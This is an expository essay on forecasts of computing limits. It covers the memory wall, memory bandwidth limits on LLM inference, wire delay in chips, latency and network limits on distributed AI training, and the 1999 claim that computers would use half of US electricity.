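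Wulf and McKee were less certain about the "memory wall" than later use of the phrase suggests. They noted that people had predicted an end to rising computer performance several times over thirty years, and that each prediction had failed because of an unstated assumption. "Our prediction of the memory wall is probably wrong too," they wrote. They thought every remedy they knew of would bring only a one-time improvement, and they asked for stranger ideas, such as having software manage a small, fast memory directly or using extra computation to save on storage.

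### Ertl's objection

Anton Ertl, in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, found that the 1% miss rate depended on an unstated assumption that compulsory misses increase with the number of instructions a program runs. A compulsory miss happens when a program accesses data for the first time, so the number of these misses depends on how much data the program uses and has almost nothing to do with how many instructions it runs. A program that works on the same data for twice as long has the same number of compulsory misses and half the miss rate.

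Suppose a program uses one gigabyte of data, DRAM delivers two gigabytes a second, and the program runs for ten minutes. Reading all the data for the first time takes half a second. With a processor a hundred times faster, the program would finish in about 6.5 seconds, including the same half second for compulsory misses. The running time can't fall below that half second, but for a long program the processor can speed up enormously before reaching that limit.

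Designers could also reduce misses by enlarging the blocks, called lines, in which a cache fetches data. A program that reads through its data in order misses once per line. Ertl pointed out that lines had grown from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 processor to 128 bytes in the Pentium 4's second-level cache, which cuts such misses to an eighth. Chip designers already knew this technique in 1994, so Wulf and McKee could have allowed for it.

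The objection holds against the argument from compulsory misses, but real caches are not perfect. A program with more data than the cache can hold has to fetch the same data repeatedly. Ertl accepted that some programs spend most of their time waiting for memory and that faster processors could increase their number. But he also expected better caches and software to free others from this wait. For example, programmers who multiply large tables of numbers often work through them in blocks small enough to fit in the cache, finishing one block before fetching the next. He thought it unclear whether more programs would hit the memory wall.

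### What happened to the wall

A decade later, McKee (2004) reviewed the controversy in *Reflections on the memory wall* and asked whether computers were hitting the wall and, if so, for which types of application. By asking about types of application, McKee already conceded something to critics such as Ertl, because the original note's claim was about computers in general.

Some types of program had clearly hit the memory wall. According to the Hot Chips slides, processors could sit idle 65 to 75% of the time in transaction processing, such as handling bank payments or orders, and 95% of the time in scientific computing. If a processor is idle 95% of the time, doubling its speed shortens the program's running time by only 2.5%.

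Elsewhere, caches delayed the memory wall. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credits their growth from kilobytes to megabytes, the addition of a second and third level of cache, and prefetching, in which the processor fetches data before the program needs it. Chipmakers also moved the circuits that control DRAM onto the processor, which shortened the path to memory. Even so, DRAM was about 100 times slower to respond than a cache, which took one or two nanoseconds.

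That comes to several hundred cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor. At Wulf and McKee's growth rates, a DRAM access would have taken about 3,500 cycles by 2008, so their figure was too high by a factor of six or more. But the same rates give about 430 cycles for 2004, when clock speeds stalled. The gap seems to have grown roughly as forecast until heat stopped processors from getting faster, and then it nearly stopped growing. Wulf and McKee had assumed that no other limit would hold processors back first.

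Wulf and McKee's main error was treating a real limit as fixed. They assumed a constant cache miss rate, although engineers could change the cache and programmers could rewrite the program. They could have found this error at the time by measuring misses in programs of different lengths. For scientific programs with huge tables of data, though, they identified the right limit and perhaps roughly the right date.

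Memory could still hold back computing after clock speeds stopped rising, because it can be slow in two ways. The 1994 forecast was about latency, the wait before the first byte arrives. Bandwidth is how many bytes arrive each second after that. Prefetching hides latency but uses more bandwidth, partly because it fetches some data that the program never needs. Adding cores also uses more bandwidth, since all the cores on a chip share the same connections to memory. Shalf (2007), of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, quoted the computer scientist Thomas Sterling's complaint that "Multicore puts us on the wrong side of the memory wall." Shalf thought this was a worthy concern but not a new problem, since a chip's arithmetic speed was still doubling every 18 months, as before, but through more cores instead of faster ones.

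### The roofline model

The roofline model gives a quick way to tell whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth holds a program back. It needs one fact about the program, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* calls this number operational intensity and recommends the method for checking whether a chip suits a job. The program's top speed on a given chip is then

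speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A graph of a chip's speed against operations per byte rises steadily, then goes flat at the chip's peak speed, like a roof. Faster memory helps only on the slope, and faster arithmetic helps only on the flat part.

SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists Nvidia's H100 with a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second. At those rates, a program has to perform about 590 operations on every byte it reads from memory to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. Few conventional programs come close, and generating text with a language model for one person at a time falls especially far short.

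A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers adjusted in training. It writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and because each token depends on the ones before, it has to use its weights again for each. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes, far too much for a cache, so the chip has to read all of it from memory for every token. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, enough to go through the weights 48 times, so it cannot give one user more than 48 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic.

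Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the program performs two operations per byte. The roofline formula then gives a speed of 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of the chip's peak. The rest of the arithmetic capacity is idle, which is a sign that memory bandwidth is the limit.

For a given model, the ceiling depends only on the chip's memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the figures for the first three chips, and Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* gives the peak for Rubin, a newer Nvidia chip.

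| Nvidia chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 69 |
| B200 | 8 | 114 |
| Rubin | 22 | 314 |

The H100 and H200 come close to a controlled experiment, because they have the same peak arithmetic speed but the H200 has more and faster memory. If arithmetic were the binding limit, the H200 would be no faster. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* cites Nvidia's claim, from its own product brief, that the H200 runs a 70-billion-weight model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100, though this is a seller's best case. Measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, the two chips would count as equal.

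Some newer models ease the limit for a single user. They divide their weights into groups and use only a few for each token, so the chip reads less from memory. With many users at once, however, different tokens need different groups, and the chip reads nearly all of them.

### Serving many users at once

Companies rarely run a chip for one user at a time. After a chip has read a weight from memory, it can use that weight for many users' tokens before moving on to the next. Adding users doesn't change the time it takes to read the weights, but it does increase the arithmetic. The table continues the example of the 70-gigabyte model on an H100, leaving out other demands on memory for now.

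| Users | Time to read the weights | Time for arithmetic | Tokens a second, all users | Tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 30 | 20.9 ms | 2.1 ms | 1,400 | 48 |
| 300 | 20.9 ms | 21.2 ms | 14,100 | 47 |
| 600 | 20.9 ms | 42.4 ms | 14,100 | 24 |

Up to about 300 users, each extra user barely slows the others. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down. Erdil uses a fuller model of this kind to work out the lowest cost per token at each speed for popular language models. A company that wants cheap tokens serves as many users at once as it can, while one that sells very fast answers has to leave much of its chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

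The table overstates the H100's performance, because a model also needs memory for the conversation. The chip stores intermediate results for every token so far, in what engineers call the KV cache, and reads them back for each new token. In Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a large open model, an 8,000-token conversation takes up about 280 megabytes. If the 70-gigabyte model needed the same, an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, would have room for only about 35 conversations and would run out of memory long before it reached 300 users. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and could hold about 250. The extra memory probably explains why it can be 1.9 times as fast with only 1.4 times the bandwidth.

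A model also produces an answer in two stages, which have different limits. During prefill, it processes the user's whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight thousands of times for each time it reads it from memory, and the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, it generates the answer token by token, and memory bandwidth is the limit. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, shows both on a roofline plot, with prefill limited by the chip's FLOP/s and decode by how much data it has to load per token.

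Epoch AI worked through the timings for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Operators can overlap the stages, using the arithmetic circuits for one group's prefill while the memory is busy with another group's decode. The time for a batch of B users is then whichever is longer:

- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

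Almost all of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the weights a thousand times. With 200 users, arithmetic takes 300 milliseconds and memory takes 969, so memory is the limit. Arithmetic becomes the limit above about 870 users, where the two times are equal. With 1,500 users, it takes 2,250 milliseconds, compared with 1,619 for memory.

Real systems fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on Nvidia GPUs and estimated that the GPUs reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, a figure that includes time lost moving data between chips. With those percentages in the two formulas, the crossover rises from 870 users to about 4,500. So memory can still be the binding limit on a rack whose specifications suggest that arithmetic is.

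Engineers have found ways to use spare arithmetic to save bandwidth, the kind of substitution Wulf and McKee had asked for. These methods would not be worthwhile if arithmetic were scarce. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass over its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode output at a given number of users and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, which roughly quadruples one part of the arithmetic per token but greatly reduces the data the chip has to read.

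### Agents and training

Longer prompts should shift the limit from memory towards arithmetic, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones and the work grows with the square of the length. Epoch AI calculates that the number of users at which arithmetic becomes the limit falls from 870 to 130 when the prompt grows from 8,000 tokens to 25,000. Yet in the same article, Epoch AI describes long requests, such as those in software engineering, as more deeply limited by memory.

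The likely explanation is that agents resend mostly the same text. An AI agent writing software takes many small steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and at each step it sends the model the whole history of its work plus a little new material. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the chip processes the entire prompt each time. But if the operator has kept the KV cache from the previous step, and 24,000 of 25,000 tokens are unchanged, the chip has to process only the 1,000 new ones. This removes most of the prefill arithmetic, but the stored history still takes up memory, and the chip still reads it for every token it generates. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* similarly describes agent work as having "extremely high prefix reuse" and long conversations that strain the capacity of HBM. Operators move some of the stored history to ordinary DRAM or to disks, then have to bring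 it back quickly when the agent takes its next step.

Agents' ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth and to memory capacity also vary widely with the task and the model's design, *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds. A simple chatbot and an agent that operates a computer may suit different chips. The paper predicts that operators will need a wider mix of processors, memory and networks, and cites specialized inference chips such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early sign.

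Training is closer to prefill than to decode. When a model learns from existing text, all the tokens are already known, so the chip can process every position at the same time. With 8,000 tokens in a pass, the example model would perform 16,000 operations for each byte of weights it reads, about 27 times what the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Memory still matters, since training stores many intermediate results and reads them back, but FLOP/s is a fairer measure of a chip for training than for inference. It has become less fair as companies do more training by having models generate answers and rewarding the good ones, because generating answers is decode and needs just as much bandwidth.

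### Measuring capacity beyond FLOP/s

Chipmakers had let memory fall behind for years. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the arithmetic speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth about fivefold. A forecaster who used the trend in arithmetic speed to predict single-user speed would have overstated its growth over a decade almost fourfold.

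Since then the balance has shifted the other way. Rubin's peak bandwidth is more than six times the H100's. Across the stock of AI chips, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold. Chip designers do not always put memory first, though. By the same article's figures, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has 50% more arithmetic than a rack of GB200s and the same memory bandwidth. Its larger HBM lets it serve more conversations, but a single user limited by bandwidth does not benefit from the extra arithmetic.

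Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 because a new chip's gain in inference performance can be much larger than its gain in FLOP/s, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. The index rates hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Communication matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip.

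Epoch AI combined this index with its data on chip sales and calculated that, in a year, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold and capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, as Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At those rates, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months and arithmetic capacity about every nine. Agent capacity grew faster because the hardware became better balanced, so each unit of arithmetic capacity in the stock of chips could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

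If the two rates lasted for two years, agent capacity would grow 21-fold and arithmetic capacity about sevenfold, so a forecast in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents would be too low by a factor of three. The early US export rules on chips for China also left out memory.

If bandwidth keeps outgrowing arithmetic, however, arithmetic will eventually become the limit again, so it would be a mistake to replace one growth rate with the other and extrapolate. For that reason, Epoch AI argued in May that the slower-growing input would determine growth in the long run. It estimated that inference capacity for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, with little difference between short and long prompts. November's 4.6-fold is higher and its 2.6-fold for arithmetic is lower, but the May and November estimates use different methods and cover different periods. The May model did not treat communication between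 chips separately, and it covered only Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, about 40% of the world's supply by FLOP/s. How long agent capacity can outgrow arithmetic also depends on the supply of HBM, which was short in 2026.

Bandwidth figures can also mislead. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some chips use no HBM at all. Groq builds memory directly into its processor, which can move data at 150 terabytes a second, against 8 for Nvidia's B200. A forecaster who tracked shipments of HBM would count such a chip as having no memory bandwidth. Memory of this kind takes up far more silicon per byte, so a large model has to be spread over many chips, which increases the traffic between them.

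## Wires and networks as the predicted limit

Chips that work together on a large model spend part of their time sending data to one another. Chip designers faced a similar problem on a smaller scale in the 1990s, when several expected the wires inside a chip to limit its speed. Since 2024 forecasters have asked whether the links between AI chips and between data centers will limit computing.

### Why thin wires are slow

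A transistor sends a signal along a wire by charging the whole wire to a new voltage. The time this takes is proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance. Both grow with length, so a wire twice as long takes four times as long to charge. Resistance also rises as wires get thinner, but capacitance per millimeter hardly changes because thinner wires also sit closer together.

The table shows how one generation of shrinking by a factor of 1.4, with no change in materials, affects two wires. One wire runs between neighboring transistors and shrinks with them. The other crosses the chip and stays the same length.

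| | Short wire | Long wire |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.71 | 1 |
| Resistance | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 1 |
| **Wire delay (R × C)** | **1** | **1.96** |
| Transistor delay | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The short wire is as fast as before, but the transistors have become 1.4 times as fast. The long wire falls behind the transistors by a factor of 2.7.

### The forecasts of the 1990s

In *Interconnect scaling* (1995), Intel engineer Mark Bohr called wires "the real limiter" of high-performance chips. He argued that packing wires closer together saves space but slows their signals. Chipmakers could make the wires taller, but this stops helping when a wire is about twice as tall as it is wide. Adding more layers of wiring would reach practical limits within a few generations. Bohr concluded that the industry would need new metals, new insulators and better circuit design.

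Two years later the industry's roadmap included a chart in which transistor delay fell with each generation and wire delay rose. In the same year Doug Matzke of Texas Instruments worked out what this would mean for processors in *Will Physical Scalability Sabotage Performance Gains?* (1997). Matzke assumed that each clock step lasts 25 gate delays, a gate being a small circuit that performs one logical operation. On a 0.1-micron chip running at 1.2 gigahertz, a signal would cross only 16% of the chip's length in one step. At 0.06 microns and 2.5 gigahertz, it would cross 5%. Matzke therefore expected performance gains to fall off and large designs that needed fast communication across the whole chip to die out.

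The worry about wires lasted into the next decade. In its 2001 roadmap, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that new materials would not be enough in the long term, and suggested optical links, radio links or stacked circuits as possible solutions.

### Short wires and long wires

Ho, Mai and Horowitz showed in *The Future of Wires* (2001) that the roadmap's chart was misleading. It used the delay of a single bare transistor, about 5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on a 0.18-micron chip, whereas a realistic gate driving four others takes about 90 picoseconds under the worst conditions. The chart also held wire length fixed, although most wires on a chip connect nearby circuits and shrink with them.

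Ho and his colleagues then projected both kinds of wire over six generations, from 0.18 to 0.035 microns, under optimistic and cautious assumptions. In the optimistic case, wires inside a block of 50,000 gates kept pace with gates until 0.05 microns. In the cautious case, they fell behind by a factor of four in total. Horowitz summarized the situation in slides from 2000: "Wires are not getting worse, they just are not getting better". An existing design would therefore keep getting faster as it shrank. But designers usually add more circuits as well, so signals between distant blocks have to cross ever more of them.

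Designers can also speed up a long wire by breaking it into segments with a small amplifier, called a repeater, between them. If they cut a wire into four, each piece takes a sixteenth of the original time, so all four together take a quarter, plus the delay of the repeaters. Delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square. Ho and colleagues calculated that a signal on such a wire takes about 55 picoseconds per millimeter at 0.18 microns and about 80 at 0.035. According to Design & Reuse's *SoC interconnect crisis*, the researcher James Meindl expected repeaters to cut the number of wiring layers that future chips would need from 80 to about 10.

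Repeaters use power, however. Spacing them for the highest speed adds 60% to the capacitance of the wire, and the chip has to charge all of it. A spacing that uses less power adds 20% and makes the signal about 13% slower. Chipmakers also replaced aluminum wires with copper, which has about a third less resistance, though the thin lining that keeps copper from leaking into the insulation offsets some of the gain. New insulators lowered the capacitance.

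### Whether wires or heat stopped the clock

At 55 picoseconds per millimeter, a signal could travel 13 millimeters in one clock cycle of a 1.4-gigahertz Pentium 4. At 10 gigahertz, the speed Intel was forecasting, it would travel less than two millimeters. Some engineers inferred that the time to cross a chip would determine the length of the clock cycle. Ho and colleagues replied that designers of fast processors let a long signal take several cycles and start sending the next one before the first arrives. Compaq's Alpha 21264 processor split its integer arithmetic into two clusters and allowed an extra cycle for results to pass between them. Intel set aside two of the Pentium 4's 20 stages for moving signals.

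With this method, the processor sometimes waits for a signal and does less work in each step, but the clock can still speed up. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, because the end of Dennard scaling made each faster chip hotter. Modern processors such as AMD's EPYC 9965 run their cores more slowly when all of them are busy. The wires inside each core are the same either way and only the power available to it differs, so the wires cannot be what slows the busy cores.

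Bohr and Matzke identified a real limit, but it did not hold back clock speeds. Much of their practical advice was still right. The industry adopted the new metals and insulators that Bohr had asked for. Matzke, and later Ho and colleagues, expected chips to consist of many small, nearly separate processors, because short wires scale well. Chipmakers did move to such chips after 2004, but mainly because of heat. In 2005 Ho gave a talk called *High-performance ULSI: the real limiter to interconnect scaling*, which reverses Bohr's title (ULSI is an old term for chips with very many transistors).

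Wires might have become the limit if clock speeds had kept rising. At the 28.8 gigahertz that the 2001 roadmap projected for 2016, a signal would move less than half a millimeter per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues also doubted that designers could make a clock cycle much shorter than eight gate delays, because the clock signal needs time to rise and fall. The Pentium 4's cycle was already down to about 14 gate delays.

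### Why AI training must synchronize

In each training step, chips run a batch of text through an AI model and work out how to change every weight so that the model would predict the text slightly better. These changes, one number per weight, are called the gradient. To train faster, companies give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients before updating their weights, because otherwise the copies would become different models.

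The largest models don't fit on one chip, so companies also split each copy of the model. Some chips hold different layers, while others share a single layer and exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, hundreds of times per step. Engineers split a layer only across very fast links, the kind that US export rules targeted in 2022. Separate copies average their gradients only once per step, so running copies at different sites is the natural way to split work over long distances.

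Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each gradient value takes two bytes. The gradient is then two terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries 100 terabits a second needs 0.16 seconds to send it. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometer of fiber, so a distance of 4,000 kilometers adds 0.02 seconds. If the chips spend five seconds computing each step, the total of 0.18 seconds lengthens training by less than 4%, even if they sit idle during the transfer. An office internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 27 minutes to send each step's gradient.

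In this example bandwidth causes most of the delay, and a company can buy more bandwidth. Links of this size exist, at least over short distances. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement for a webinar, describes one that carries 136 terabits a second between data centers 83 kilometers apart, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Telecompaper reported that DriveNets, which supplied the link, calls the result the first commercial AI supercluster with widely separated sites. Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

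### The latency wall

Links inside a cluster pose a harder problem, because some of their delay does not shrink as bandwidth grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modeled how large a training run could get in three months with the hardware of the time. They found that chips would spend more and more of their time waiting for data beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run beyond about 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible however many chips a company bought.

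The first limit comes from cutting the work into ever smaller pieces. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *d* rows each takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers. If *d* halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth and the data only to a quarter, so each chip moves twice as much data per operation. The H100 reaches this limit at a smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than bandwidth.

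Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the second limit, the latency wall. Let N be the number of weights, B the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers, t the delay each time chips exchange results, and T the time allowed for training.

- A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens of training text per weight, so training takes 20N/B steps.
- Each layer has two multiplications, and the model goes through its layers once forward and once back, so a step lasts at least 4 × L × t.
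- All the steps have to fit into T, which gives N ≤ (T × B) / (80 × L × t).

With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. At four million tokens a batch, that is enough to train a model of nearly 400 trillion weights, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Extra chips would not help, because the steps have to happen one after another.

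The result is very sensitive to batch size. Doubling the batch doubles the largest possible model and so quadruples the FLOP. Beyond the critical batch size, extra text in a batch adds little, and nobody had published a reliable rule for how that critical size grows. Epoch AI noted that a paper published days before its own had found faster growth than Epoch had assumed. Using that paper's figure would raise the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to about 3 × 10³⁰.

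A few months earlier, Epoch AI had put the latency wall between 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. It assumed batches of 60 million tokens but also longer delays, of up to 50 microseconds for each exchange between servers. If the batch could grow with the cube root of the model's size, the range became 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³². The forecast compared four limits on AI training up to 2030 and found that power and chip supply would hold training back well before the latency wall did. Distance between data centers mattered even less. Two trips around an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber would take 110 milliseconds, which leaves time for 240 million steps in 300 days.

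Epoch AI expected training to reach the first limit in about three years, around the end of 2027. By its own figures, it would take closer to four, since the largest known run had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. It is too early to judge the forecast. The largest run in 2025, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one-fortieth of the limit. Like Wulf and McKee's memory wall, the forecast depends on a number that engineers may be able to change, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph named that number and showed how far the limit would move if it changed.

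### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presented a design for a 10-gigawatt training run, which would need more power than any single American power plant can supply. The design places data centers beside 23 gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia and connects them in a ring of fiber.

| | |
|---|---|
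| Spare power per site | 300 to 800 megawatts |
| Chips | 3.7 million GPUs in 51,000 racks |
| Training run | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days |
| Model | 72 trillion weights, of which each token uses 4 trillion |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens, processed in 4.8 seconds |
| Fiber ring | 4,800 kilometers, 6,000 terabits a second |
| Time to synchronize | 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 of travel |
| Cost of the network | $410 million |
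| Cost of the buildings | about $90 billion |
| Cost of the racks | about $150 billion |

The links would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would add less than 1% to the cost of the buildings, mostly for digging trenches. Even if the chips stopped during each data exchange, training would take at most five days longer.

The design depends heavily on its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. The largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3, a well-documented Chinese model, was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the run would need 17 times as many steps. Each step would last about 0.27 seconds, of which synchronization would take 0.22. Extra fiber could shorten the time needed to send the data, but not the 0.024 seconds the signal spends traveling, which would still be 9% of a step.

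The power supply is also tighter than it looks. The 23 plants' spare capacity totals almost exactly 10 gigawatts, averaged over the year. Most of it would be unavailable on the hot afternoons that utilities keep such plants for. Epoch AI doesn't expect these plants to be available and uses them only as a sign of how much power each area might have.

Epoch AI concluded that developers could spread training over thousands of kilometers, but it expected them to build single sites of several gigawatts first and link distant sites only when they could not get enough power in one place. Any long link can fail, a cable across several states needs many permits, and a future training method might need more communication than distant sites can provide. Crusoe, a data center developer, said it had designed its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. Utilities, however, prefer several moderate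 customers to one enormous one, and Microsoft was already planning a network of large AI sites that could train together.

Epoch AI also deliberately assumed a hard case, in which the whole 10 gigawatts would go to learning from existing text. Companies would actually use much of it to have models generate text and practice tasks, which different sites can do with far less communication.

### Synchronizing less often

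Synchronizing less often also saves bandwidth. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy for many steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. A coordinator averages the changes and sends back a new common version. If the sites in the earlier example synchronized every 100 steps and spread the transfer over the interval, sending their 16 terabits would require only 32 gigabits a second.

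But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Recent experiments have measured this effect in several ways. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which tests a version of DiLoCo that adjusts the interval between exchanges during training, uses the logarithm of perplexity, called validation loss. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, compares scores on tests of language ability.

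| Experiment | Measure | Every step | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, 2 machines | Perplexity (lower is better) | 34.13 | 35.35 (every 128 steps), 36.37 (every 512) |
| The same, 4 machines | Perplexity | 34.12 | 33.33 (every 128 steps), 35.99 (every 512) |
| *AutoLoCo* | Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.723 | 2.802 (DiLoCo), 2.784 (AutoLoCo) |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 5 billion weights | Average test score (higher is better) | 70.1 | 69.8 |

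DiLoCo's loss in the AutoLoCo experiment corresponds to a perplexity about 8% higher, and AutoLoCo reduces that increase to about 6%. The Google team's gap of 0.3 points is smaller than the differences between some of its repeated runs, and the team found that its method kept up with ordinary training in models of up to nine billion weights. From, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reported in *DeToNATION* that a related approach, which exchanges only part of the data at each step, reached a validation loss similar to that of full synchronization at a much higher speed.

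Douillard (2026), who helped lead the Google work, reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that a model with 12 billion weights was trained across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is ordinary bandwidth between data centers. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. But the model has only about 1/80 as many weights as the trillion-weight example, and nobody has published a comparable test near that size. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) adds that most studies compare loss and perplexity and report little about how well the models do after fine-tuning, the later training that turns them into useful assistants.

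Sites can also send each number with fewer bits. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated long fiber links and found that 5 bits per value were enough for a very small model, which let each wavelength of light carry three times as many updates as 16 bits would. But rounding errors can build up. With 4 bits, the model's loss was 2% worse after 40 exchanges and 86% worse after 640. The problem disappeared when the coordinator applied the same rounded update as the sites, which kept all the copies identical.

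By Epoch AI's figures, full synchronization is so cheap for a company that can lay fiber that accepting even a small loss of quality to avoid it seems a poor trade. The Google team wants looser links for a different reason, which is hardware failure. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training each failure interrupts all the other chips. In the team's simulations, ordinary training got useful work from 58% of such a cluster, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Splitting the cluster into eight loosely connected groups raised that to 88%.

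## The 1999 forecast that computers would use half of US electricity

In 1999 two American writers forecast that computers and the internet could use half of the country's electricity within ten years. They were wrong by a wide margin. During the 2010s, data centers did several times more computing on almost the same amount of electricity. Some planners came to assume that this would continue, and they were wrong too.

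### The claim

Peter Huber, a Forbes columnist, and Mark Mills, a consultant, published the forecast in Forbes in May 1999 under the title "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". Mills had done the calculations for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal group. Amory Lovins, who campaigns for energy efficiency, disputed the figures. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) includes the article and the emails that followed.

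Huber and Mills put the internet's electricity use at 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 8% of the US total. Adding the power needed to make and run computers and chips that were not online brought the share to 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. They conceded that chips were becoming more efficient but said demand for computing was growing faster. Mills later told Congress that policies to reduce coal use would conflict with this demand, in effect treating electricity as the input that would hold computing back.

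The article's own figures gave some reason to doubt its forecast. Huber and Mills cited an industry forecast in which the best chip would go from 21 million transistors at 400 megahertz to 1,400 million at 1,800 megahertz in about a decade. Its switching capacity would grow 300-fold, but its power would rise only from 90 watts to 175. Most of the growth in electricity use therefore had to come from far more machines running for far more hours.

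Anyone could also have checked the forecast against national electricity use. If computers started at 13% of consumption and all other uses stayed constant, total consumption would have to grow by 74% in ten years, or 5.7% a year, for computers to reach half. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) quotes the actual growth rates that Jay Hakes, who ran the federal Energy Information Administration, gave Congress. Electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1% a year after that, while the internet was spreading.

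### The Berkeley laboratory's count

Jonathan Koomey worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California that had measured the power use of office equipment for years. In December 1999, he, Kawamoto and colleagues went through Mills's estimate item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. Mills's detailed total was 295 TWh, more than half of it from large computers, web sites and telephone exchanges.

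| Equipment | Mills (TWh) | Berkeley (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts each, not 250 |
| Web sites | 52 | 2.1 | Several sites share a server, which draws 0.3 kilowatts, not 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 0.2 kilowatts each, not 1 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 0.2 kilowatts for 7 hours a week, not 1 kilowatt for 12 |
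| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kilowatts each, not 1 |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kilowatts each, not 1 |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kilowatt-hours per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |
| **Total** | **295** | **36** | |

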